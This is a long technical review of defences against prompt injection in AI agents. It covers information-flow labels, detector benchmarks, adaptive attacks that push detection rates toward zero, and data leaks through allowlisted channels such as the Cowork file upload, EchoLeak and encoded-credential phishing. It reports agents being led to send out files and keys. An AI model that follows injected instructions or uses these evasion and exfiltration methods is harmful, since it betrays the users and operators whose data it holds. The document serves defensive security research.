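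These are also the tasks that attackers exploit most easily. Ma and colleagues tested a fixed attack on an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of task that specified the action. Refusing tasks that leave the choice open therefore reduces risk, but it also prevents useful work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept this limit on agents, with designs that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The support agent could still handle most lost-parcel tickets, since they need the same few steps, but a general assistant would lose much of its appeal.

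Labels also tend to spread until they block harmless work, a problem known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in groups of agents that remember everything they have handled. Sensitive labels spread further when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents were linked directly, and giving the sensitive tools to particular agents contained the labels better. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement fully prevented harmless work from being blocked, so operators also need a controlled way to remove labels. The simulation included neither label removal nor language models, so it shows how labels spread but gives little evidence of how many real tasks would fail.

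### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write a policy for what each tool may accept, and *SPA* (2026) observes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard to think through himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it. Overly cautious policies also bring back approval fatigue.

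A rule can also be safe but too strict to be useful. In one set of tests in *APPA* (2026), FIDES policies blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries of data but also all 30 authorised ones, because they did not tie each record to the person entitled to receive it. The shop would have the same problem if it labelled the whole customer table "staff only", because its agent could then never tell a customer about her own parcel.

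Language models may be able to help draft the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a model to turn a one-page written policy into checks on tool calls, taking a majority vote over five attempts. This produced three or four rules for each of AgentDojo's settings, few enough for a person to review, though the reviewer would still have to notice if a rule was missing.

### Where the guarantees stop

CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend from one agent to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator put a summary of database contents into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database then made the notification agent email job applicants' details to an outside address. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models,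 the average attack success rate was 12.9% for unprotected agents, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when unprotected, so a fixed set of attacks can no longer measure how much the design adds for the strongest models.

Secrets can also leak through what a program does. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it alone, so an unchanged value can reveal the secret. FIDES deliberately doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choice of steps, because blocking them would forbid too many ordinary calls. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its labels follow every such flow. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

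Labels cannot establish that a permitted value is true. In the shop's program, the tracking page can supply any of three statuses, and "lost" leads to a refund proposal. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The page can select only an action that the plan already contains. CaMeL therefore doesn't stop the tracking-page fraud unless a policy refuses refunds that depend on untrusted values. Similarly, an email can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, which the agent then delivers to the right person. Meta says its Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers either.

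For refunds, the shop needs better evidence, such as a status from the carrier's authenticated interface. A staff member's approval should apply only to the refund. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps approval to perform an action separate from permission to trust data. Without that separation, approving one refund could mark the hostile page as trusted for the rest of the task.

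### Labels for the sidecar

A sidecar that inspects only network traffic cannot determine whether a sentence in an email came from the order database or from a web page. Labels could record the source. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each tool response according to the server that sent it, and blocking a later call if any argument's label exceeds the receiving server's clearance. With labels for individual customers, the shop's sidecar could stop customer 2210's history from going to customer 1042 even if the model had reworded it so that a DLP scan would miss it.

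However, the labels must stay attached to the text as it passes through the model. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) examines a system that checks labels at a special transfer point. Once an agent had read a document in full, it could paste the text into an ordinary argument without the label. In the tests, returning a reference to the document instead of its text prevented this, provided the agent had no other copy. A cautious sidecar would give any unlabelled text the most restrictive label in the session.

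An operator who cannot change the harness can still keep one label per session at the tool gateway, like the "outside_text" field in the shop's log. This label is easy to add, but enforcing it strictly would probably keep the agent from finishing many tasks, since the agent with one label per conversation completed only 20% of Slack tasks. Holding suspicious calls for review would let the agent finish some of those tasks but would require more approvals. The gateway should store the labels itself, because an attacker who controls the harness could otherwise mark a hostile page as trusted.

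## Do prompt-injection detectors hold up when the attacker adapts?

An operator who can't label every piece of text or hold every email for review has to rely partly on a detector to catch hostile text before the agent reads it. Most published catch rates come from fixed collections of attacks, but real attackers can rewrite a failed attack and try again. When researchers tested detectors against attacks adapted this way, high catch rates fell sharply, in several cases to almost zero.

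### Why a fixed test set misleads

A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, usually against a different model with no detector in front of it, so their writers had little reason to make them hard to detect. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that many attacks in the standard benchmarks have obvious markers, such as special tags. They built a simple defence called the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success against a GPT-4o agent from 57.69% to zero. They concluded that the benchmark was too easy, and when they wrote stronger attacks, 30% succeeded.

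Errors in a benchmark can also mislead. Agent Security Bench, another common test, added attacker-controlled tools to the agent's selection and counted any call to them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate against an undefended GPT-4o agent fell from about 74% to 9%, which means that most of the original attacks had succeeded because of how the benchmark worked.

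Attacks from real websites are a more realistic starting point, but they are also weak when replayed unchanged. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathered injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year, and these succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed. An automated attacker then revised each injection after seeing how the agent had responded to it. The revised versions succeeded 78.79% of the time on average across the agents tested, and up to 95.41%. The collection may make real attacks look cruder than they are, because a classifier and 25 pattern rules selected the candidate pages, which excluded any injection that got past both.

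The choice of statistic can also hide failures. Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector's scores rank attacks above harmless text, but an operator has to pick one threshold and act on it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested Attention Tracker, which checks whether a model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to an injected one. On one benchmark, it had a perfect AUC of 1.00 but missed 69% of attacks at its working threshold.

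Static tests remain common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses six fixed types of attack, gives the attacker no feedback and excludes adaptive attackers. Such a test can identify a bad detector and help compare false alarms, but it can't show how a detector will perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

### What an adaptive test gives the attacker

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, gets feedback after each attempt and has a limited number of attempts. Revealing the defence follows a principle of cryptography, associated with Auguste Kerckhoffs's work of 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. It is also realistic for prompt-injection detectors, since Protect AI and Meta publish their classifiers for anyone to download.

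Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which give the attacker different amounts of feedback. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the text affects the result. At the middle level, the attacker sees outputs and numerical scores. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output, such as the agent's reply.

The main families of attack need different levels of access:

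- Gradient-based attacks need white-box access, because they use the model's internals to work out which change to the text would help most.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to the goal. It needs replies from the defended system and a way to score them.
- Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and have a language model write variations on the promising ones. They need the same access as reinforcement learning.
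- Human red-teaming needs only somewhere to submit text and a view of what the agent does with it.

All four attacks repeatedly propose texts, score them and keep the best. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable against language models and generally recommend the other three, which an outside attacker can mount without seeing the model's weights.

### Twelve defences and more than 500 people

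In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three used special prompts and three retrained the model. Four were detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two were DataSentinel and MELON, which depend on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their originally published results. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

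The team tested the detectors and MELON with a search-based attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries each. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with this adaptive search. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
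|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 20 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four detectors lowered the adaptive success rate by ten points or less. They increased the number of queries the attacker needed, but 20 or 30 is still very few. Even with PIGuard, the best of the four, attackers succeeded in 71% of scenarios. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so every row of the table would have looked perfectly safe in a static test. PromptGuard made no difference to that model's adaptive rate. The rate was higher with Protect AI, but the team left out some scenarios for that detector alone, so the increase doesn't mean that the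 detector helped attackers.

MELON detects prompt injection by running the agent a second time without the user's request and looking for tool calls that match those in the normal run. Against an agent using Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios. This attacker happened upon texts that triggered the harmful call only in the normal run, so MELON found no match. When given a full description of MELON, the attacker learned to cause that difference on purpose and succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

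DataSentinel detects prompt injections by checking whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to replace an application's task with another, for example to make a sentiment classifier label text as spam or not spam. The application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and DataSentinel missed the attack every time. The successful text redefined the task in ordinary language, so the detecting model could still repeat its key.

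More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers didn't tell participants which defences were in place, but participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

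The results are more mixed when measured by the share of individual submissions that worked. In the MELON challenge, that share fell from 11.1% without the defence to 0.4% with it when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, though the most persistent participants still succeeded. In the PromptGuard challenge, the share was higher with the detector than without it for five of the six models, probably because participants differed in skill or practice rather than because the detector made agents easier to attack.

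Two conditions made these tests hard on detectors. The automated attacker saw each detector's verdict and confidence score, which most real attackers would not. The agents also ran on models that are now more than a year old, and some newer ones resist injection far better. Neither is a reason to trust the published catch rates. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited layer. They didn't run the automated attack against designs such as CaMeL, which plan before reading untrusted text, because it would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

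### How much access the attacker needs

The steepest falls in detection come from white-box tests. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past each more than half the time. Protect AI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks. After the researchers optimised the attacks against both the classifier and the agent, it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. A filter that looks for improbable strings of words caught 65% of attacks from an optimiser that ignored the filter, but only 1% once the optimiser took it into account.

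One tested agent, based on Llama 3 8B, followed only 9% of injections in ordinary attacks, even with no defence. Under adaptive attack, it followed more than half, whichever of the tested defences it used.

Jia and colleagues got a similar result with Attention Tracker. On the benchmark where it had caught every attack, it missed 66% when the optimiser could change only the text leading into the injected instruction, and 96% when it could change the instruction too. On the harder benchmark, it missed every attack. Every text that evaded the detector still made the model do what the attacker wanted.

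White-box results prove that evasion is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider. Both teams used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, and tested each attack on 25 to 100 cases. The shop's attacker could download an open classifier and run the same kind of optimisation against it, but not against a hosted model whose weights are secret.

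Attackers with far less access have also done well. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with three stages of attack, moving to the next only when the previous one failed. They began with the benchmark's own attacks, then tried seven fixed, deceptive templates, and finally let a language model revise the attack over ten rounds using feedback from the defence. The Sanitizer stopped every attack in the first stage, but attacks succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the second and another 17.5% in the third. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, had a published attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. In this test, the total across the three stages was 75.5%. Most of that came from the seven templates, before the attacker had received any feedback, so the low published rate had depended on the style of the benchmark's attacks.

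The Sanitizer did better, perhaps because it rewrites the whole tool result, so it depends less on spotting the exact words of an attack. But the attacker had only ten rounds, so 30% is better read as a minimum success rate for a determined attacker.

A detector that holds up at first can fail abruptly when the attacker is allowed more attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets and had an automated attacker try to extract them through ordinary conversation, with ten attempts per round. One defence screened the attacker's messages with pattern rules and a language-model classifier. In the first 25 rounds, only the unprotected chatbot gave up all the secrets. The input screen was the first defence to fail, at round 39, after nearly 400 attempts. A written instruction never to reveal credentials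 lasted ten rounds longer.

In each campaign that broke a defence, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then broke through in a single round. A tester who stopped after 250 attempts would have concluded that the input screen held. The study covers only direct injection, which limits its use as a guide to agents, and some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Most defences appear to have faced just one long campaign, so luck may have affected the order in which they failed.

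### Robust models and robust detectors

An attack on a defended agent must evade the detector and then get the model to follow it, so a low success rate for the whole system doesn't show whether the detector or the model stopped the attacks. For example, the fixed attack had a zero success rate against GPT-5 Mini with or without a detector.

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. Some flagged an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that detects injections well will resist them as an agent, or the reverse.

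Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 is about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic reports these rates as a measure of its model-level defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from a public Gray Swan contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Because the transferred attacks are a fixed set, the Google DeepMind team built a stronger adaptive attacker to see how much of this resistance would remain.

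Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and a list of the best attempts so far, and can make a combined 320 queries per scenario. Each of the 100 scenarios has a user's task and an unrelated tool call that the attacker wants the model to make. For the Gemini models, the researchers switched off all external safety filters, so those results measure the model alone. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

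| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The best model did far better than the rest, but it still failed in a third of the scenarios. The attacker's strength mattered just as much. When the attacker ran on any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries. A model that seems immune now may therefore look weaker once attackers have better models.

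These figures probably overstate the danger of serious harm. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions, such as logging a health reading during a task about tutoring. The researchers chose them to test whether a model ignores instructions in tool results even when nothing about them looks malicious. A model may be quicker to refuse a request to send away a customer database. But some harmful requests also look like routine work, such as a fraudulent refund for a lost parcel.

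Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with outside filters switched on. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with all its included defences, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their attacker, this time running on GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries. An openly available attack tool succeeded in 2.

The filters may not explain all of the difference between this result and the same model's 97% failure rate in the main test, because the small test also had different scenarios, openly malicious goals, a weaker attacker and a much smaller budget. The researchers reported no run of the small test with the filters off, so the filters' share of the protection is unknown. The result does show that a commercial system can fail within 25 tries even with its filters on.

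### From one attempt to a hundred

Success rates for a single attempt make a defence look safer than it is, because an attacker rarely stops at one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. Over 1,000 attempts, it rises to about 63%. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate for Claude Opus 4.7.

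The measured figure for that model after 100 attempts was 5–6%, lower than the formula's 9.5%. Rounding could account for the whole gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would appear as 0.1% and give about 5.8%. Real attempts also differ from the formula. Some scenarios are much harder than others, so successes cluster in the easy ones and the total grows more slowly. But attackers also learn from failure, which improves later attempts and makes the total grow faster.

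The attacker's learning may explain part of the result for Gemini 4 Argon. The model resisted 150 queries in 87% of scenarios. If every query had carried the same independent risk, it would have resisted 320 queries in about 74% of scenarios (0.87 raised to the power 320/150), but it did so in 66%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could account for some of the difference.

Attackers can also reuse strategies that worked on earlier targets. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no stored strategies and could not save any, but in only 5% when it could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker's memory before each scenario would miss this effect.

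For the online shop, the number of attempts matters more than the number of attackers. One person who opens 100 tickets has 100 chances, and can read the replies to see what went wrong. An attacker who controls a tracking page gets another chance each time the agent loads it. So even a very low success rate per attempt doesn't justify giving the agent access to the whole customer table.

### Why stacked detectors share their misses

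If one detector misses some attacks, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, an attack would get past both only 1% of the time. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If the first detector misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 70% of those, 7% get past both, which is hardly better than using the first detector alone.

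Detectors that work in similar ways are likely to miss the same attacks. Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and PIGuard, for example, were all trained on known attacks, so an attack that resembles none of these may look harmless to all three. Many of the texts that succeeded for Nasr and colleagues read like routine office instructions. A detector that sees only the text, and not the user's request, would have to flag many legitimate messages to catch them.

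Filters that miss some of the same attacks give less protection against an adaptive attacker, who searches for those attacks instead of trying attacks at random. Adding a detector then protects the agent only to the extent that it makes attacks that pass every filter harder to find. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working against several guardrails combined.

Other evidence is more favorable to combining different mechanisms. Munirathinam tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. An attacker who knew its weakness reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. The full prompt-shield system, which adds pattern rules, a trained classifier and a detector that compares text with known attacks, caught all 20 of the same texts. Without the trained classifier, it caught 14. But the attacker had tailored those texts to the style detector alone. A different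 tailored attack reduced the catches of the detector that compares texts with known attacks from 19 out of 20 to none. The test therefore supports using different kinds of detector, but it doesn't show how well the full system would withstand an attack on all of them at once.

Deep and colleagues attacked a whole stack, which combined an input screen, delimiters around the user's text and several kinds of security instruction. Each defense failed within 277 rounds when used alone, but the full stack lasted all 500 rounds without revealing a secret. However, 23 of the 5,000 attempts extracted small pieces of other protected text. This is evidence that layers can help, even against an attacker who receives feedback from all of them. But it comes from one campaign against one older model, and the attacker was only trying to make a chatbot reveal what was in its prompt, so it doesn't show how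 well a stack would protect an agent with many tools.

A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt reduced leaks to zero across 15,000 attempts, some with the filter alone and some with the full stack. However, the researchers scored replies by looking for the secrets in plain text, much as the filter did, so a reply containing an encoded secret could have passed the filter and still been counted as safe.

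A second layer helps most when it depends on something the attacker's wording can't change. The shop's rule that a record must belong to the customer named in the token meets this condition because the check doesn't use the hostile text as input. An attacker could use the same sentence against a third classifier as against the other two, and the third would add its own false alarms.

### What defenders can change

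These results may not fully apply to real deployments, where defenders can hide the detector's scores, limit how often anyone can try, and retrain the detector when they find new attacks. Most published tests leave out at least two of these measures.

Hiding a detector's scores takes away the attacker's best guide. Hiding the target model's reasoning had a similar but modest benefit in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 92% of attacks when its reasoning was visible and 100% when it was hidden. But MELON failed in 76% of scenarios against an attacker who didn't know it was there, and the contest participants never saw a detector's score either. An attacker can also infer a block from what the agent does. If the shop's agent answers most tickets within a minute but leaves one for a human, the customer may guess that a detector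 flagged it.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests detectors that examine a model's internal activity against an attacker who refines each text using the model but cannot see the detector's scores. This setup reasonably approximates an outsider who practises on a public model and then attacks a private deployment, but it does not cover one who also learns from blocked attempts.

Rate limits restrict how many attempts an attacker can make in a given time. If the shop allowed three tickets a day per account, an attacker would need 34 days to make 100 attempts from one account, but only a day with 34 accounts, so the limit's strength depends on how well the shop checks new accounts. Prompt-shield goes further by tracking suspicious behaviour from each source. In one of Munirathinam's tests, ten attempts that scored just below the threshold made the system block a later, less suspicious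 one from the same source. This worked in a software test but has not yet been shown to work against an attacker who spreads attempts across many accounts.

Attackers can also get around a rate limit by practising on another model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, strategies collected from attacks on an older Gemini model raised the share of scenarios broken within 150 queries from 9% to 27%. A stronger attacker gained almost nothing from the same strategies because it could find good ones on its own.

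The evidence on retraining is mixed. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, followed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of those from the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues. DataSentinel also failed, although its developers had included an optimising attacker in its training. But Gemini 4 Argon's lead over earlier Gemini models shows that developers can make at least the model itself much more robust. Retraining a detector every week might not stop new attacks. It could shorten how long each one works, but none of these studies measured that.

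A convincing test would put all three measures in place and give the attackers a realistic chance to overcome them. It would use a current model and a current detector, with the detector's threshold fixed in advance at a false-alarm rate that an operator would accept. The attackers would include skilled people as well as automated tools. They would know the design and could practise without limit on their own copy, but in the live system they would see only what a customer sees, and would face account limits and regular retraining of the detector. They would keep what they learned from one scenario to the next.

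The testers would run every scenario with the detector off, with it on, and with each combination of detectors, with a new search for attacks against each setup. They would report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 live attempts, along with the cost to the attacker. If the detector still reduced that share by a large factor at 1,000 attempts, its defenders would be right that the published tests are too pessimistic. If the share was the same with and without the detector after a few dozen attempts, the detector would only briefly delay an attacker.

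## Can an outbound filter tell a leak from legitimate traffic?

When hostile text gets past a detector, an operator can still try to stop data from leaving. Supporters of outbound filtering rely on a short allowlist, which leaves an attacker nowhere to send the data, and a DLP scan of whatever the list permits. Critics answer that an agent has to communicate to be useful, and any channel it uses for work can also carry stolen data.

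Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel, which hosts sandboxes for agents, argues for filtering in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. A program with open internet access can upload whatever it can read without escaping its microVM. Tuttle would give each sandbox only the connections its task needs, and only while it needs them. A coding agent might reach a package registry during set-up, lose that access before any generated code runs, and finish with no outbound access. In the test that Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes, OpenShell stopped the data leak with a policy of this kind, which allowed connections only to the model's endpoint.

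Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, counters that allowlists control where a message goes and DLP looks for recognisable text in it. Neither stops data hidden in an ordinary-looking message to a permitted address. Butler Lampson described this as the confinement problem in 1973. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, says it blocks known leak routes outright, but concedes that an agent can leak one bit by making or not making a tool call, if the attacker can observe the effect.

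Both sides can be right, since a filter may stop bulk theft and still let small amounts of data through. Its practical usefulness depends on how much can leave through connections the operator has approved. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, whole files or keys could leave that way.

### The Claude Cowork leak

The virtual machine in which Claude Cowork runs code can reach only approved domains. These must include Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without the model. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could be leaked through that API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the problem to isolation flaws in Claude's code environment that PromptArmor says were already known and unresolved.

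The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with the agent. Hidden instructions in the file told the agent to upload other files to Anthropic with the attacker's access key. Anthropic's address was on the allowlist, so the proxy let the request through, as the sandbox was designed to do, and the files arrived in the attacker's account. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that the allowlist was meant to help protect users against this kind of theft.

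Anthropic's engineers now think of each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address, rather than as a filter on destinations, as they once did. When they approved the API for model calls, they also allowed file uploads to anybody's account. Most large services pose the same problem, because a code host or storage provider serves honest and dishonest customers from the same address.

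To fix this, a proxy now inspects traffic to the API and accepts only the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy only has to check whose account a request would use, which is much easier than judging whether a file is sensitive. Vercel's firewall can also match requests by path and method, but according to Tuttle, it does so only for domains the operator has configured that way. Other approved traffic passes through encrypted.

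Someone has to write such a rule for each service. If the online shop's support agent can reach an email provider, the rule has to specify which account there belongs to the shop. A carrier's website is harder to write a rule for, because anyone can look up a parcel and requests carry no token identifying the shop. The shop has to restrict what the request contains instead, by letting the tracking tool send only a parcel number.

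### A leak that the user asked for

In the Cowork case, the file conflicted with what the user wanted, which was at least a clue. That clue was missing in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, because an employee had unwittingly entered the instructions. They made Claude Code send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

The content classifiers therefore had nothing unusual to flag. The prompt read like routine task instructions, and reading a configuration file and contacting a server are normal steps in setting up software. The engineers think a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too. The prompt also included an instruction to encode the credentials first, so a DLP scan for the usual key format might well have missed them.

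Whatever the agent or the employee believed, an egress rule would have blocked the connection to the unlisted server, and a file rule would have kept the agent from reading the credentials. The file rule is stronger because a plain allowlist would have let the credentials through if the prompt had told the agent to send them through an approved address, as in the Cowork leak. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files freely, so operators who want a file rule have to add it themselves.

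### Approved servers that pass data on

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending an employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the leak to an injection classifier that missed the email, a filter that failed to remove a link from Copilot's answer, and an allowlisted Microsoft service that relayed the request to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and no one is known to have exploited it. Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content.

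In October 2026 the security startup AIR published a related flaw in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could get an approved server to contact an unapproved one and pass data to it, while the sandbox's network filter detected only the approved connection. Vercel had changed nothing by the time AIR published the flaw, and told AIR that it needed time to find a patch.

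Relays are a serious problem for allowlists because the agent connects to an approved server, which can then forward the data elsewhere. A proxy can inspect what the agent sends to that server, but it cannot control what the server does next. The operator can remove a relay from the list only after someone has recognised it as one.

Other leaks came from ordinary gaps in the filter. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web requests but not to name lookups, which can also carry data. A later flaw involved how the same product handles credentials. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), Docker recorded which destinations a developer had approved for a key but didn't check them again on later runs, so a malicious add-on update could make Docker send the key to an attacker's server. The logs didn't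 show that Docker had added a key to the request, so the request looked legitimate. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

These gaps are flaws in particular products more than in allowlists in general, since a complete filter covers name lookups and rechecks destinations. But complete filters seem hard to build. Willison had been impressed by how Claude's web-fetching tool was designed to prevent leaks, but he reports that a researcher found a hole in it in 2026. Some operators have no filter at all. IBM researchers tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and found that one ran code in a container with no outbound restrictions. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) add that developers had assumed that a cloud platform safe enough for ordinary software, with its existing logging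 and monitoring, would be safe enough for an agent.

A filter also has to be on the route the data takes. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used a planted email to make the agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and security software might have had no record of it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. A sidecar in the customer's cluster would have missed it too.

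### What DLP can and can't recognise

If the allowlist includes a destination, the filter can check only the message and its circumstances. The table sorts leaks by how well DLP can detect them.

| What leaves | Does DLP catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Data in a known format, such as a card number | Usually | The pattern and checksum match |
| An exact customer record | Usually, if the text is unchanged | Its hashes match the operator's own |
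| A planted marker | Yes, if the marker itself leaves intact | Honest traffic has almost no reason to contain it |
| An unusual volume of data | Yes, if it is well above normal | Counting works whatever the data looks like |
| Encoded or paraphrased data | Often not | The text no longer matches anything on file |
| Small amounts over a long time | Rarely, unless the filter keeps a running total | Each message looks harmless |
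| Data sent through a permitted action | Not from the content alone | The same content may be proper for another recipient or purpose |

Even the easier cases involve some guesswork. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway that scans prompts before they reach outside model providers. It combines pattern rules with a trained model because whether a number is sensitive can depend on the surrounding text. Depending on the use case, the gateway blocks the request, removes the sensitive values, or swaps them for realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. Accuracy varies with the type of data, so the company uses data loss prevention (DLP) to reduce exposure but doesn't treat it as a guarantee.

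Planted markers raise few false alarms, but they work only if the thief takes one. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula. If the agent can see m real keys and k planted ones, an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, and the scanner misses a planted key with probability β, then

P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

If the sandbox holds one real key and four planted ones, and the filter misses 1% of planted keys, the chance of detecting a leak of one key chosen at random is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. That chance falls sharply if anything in the agent's context shows which key works. A credential broker improves the odds because it keeps real keys out of the sandbox, so any key that leaves is a planted one. The method works less well for customer records, because the agent needs the real ones to do its job.

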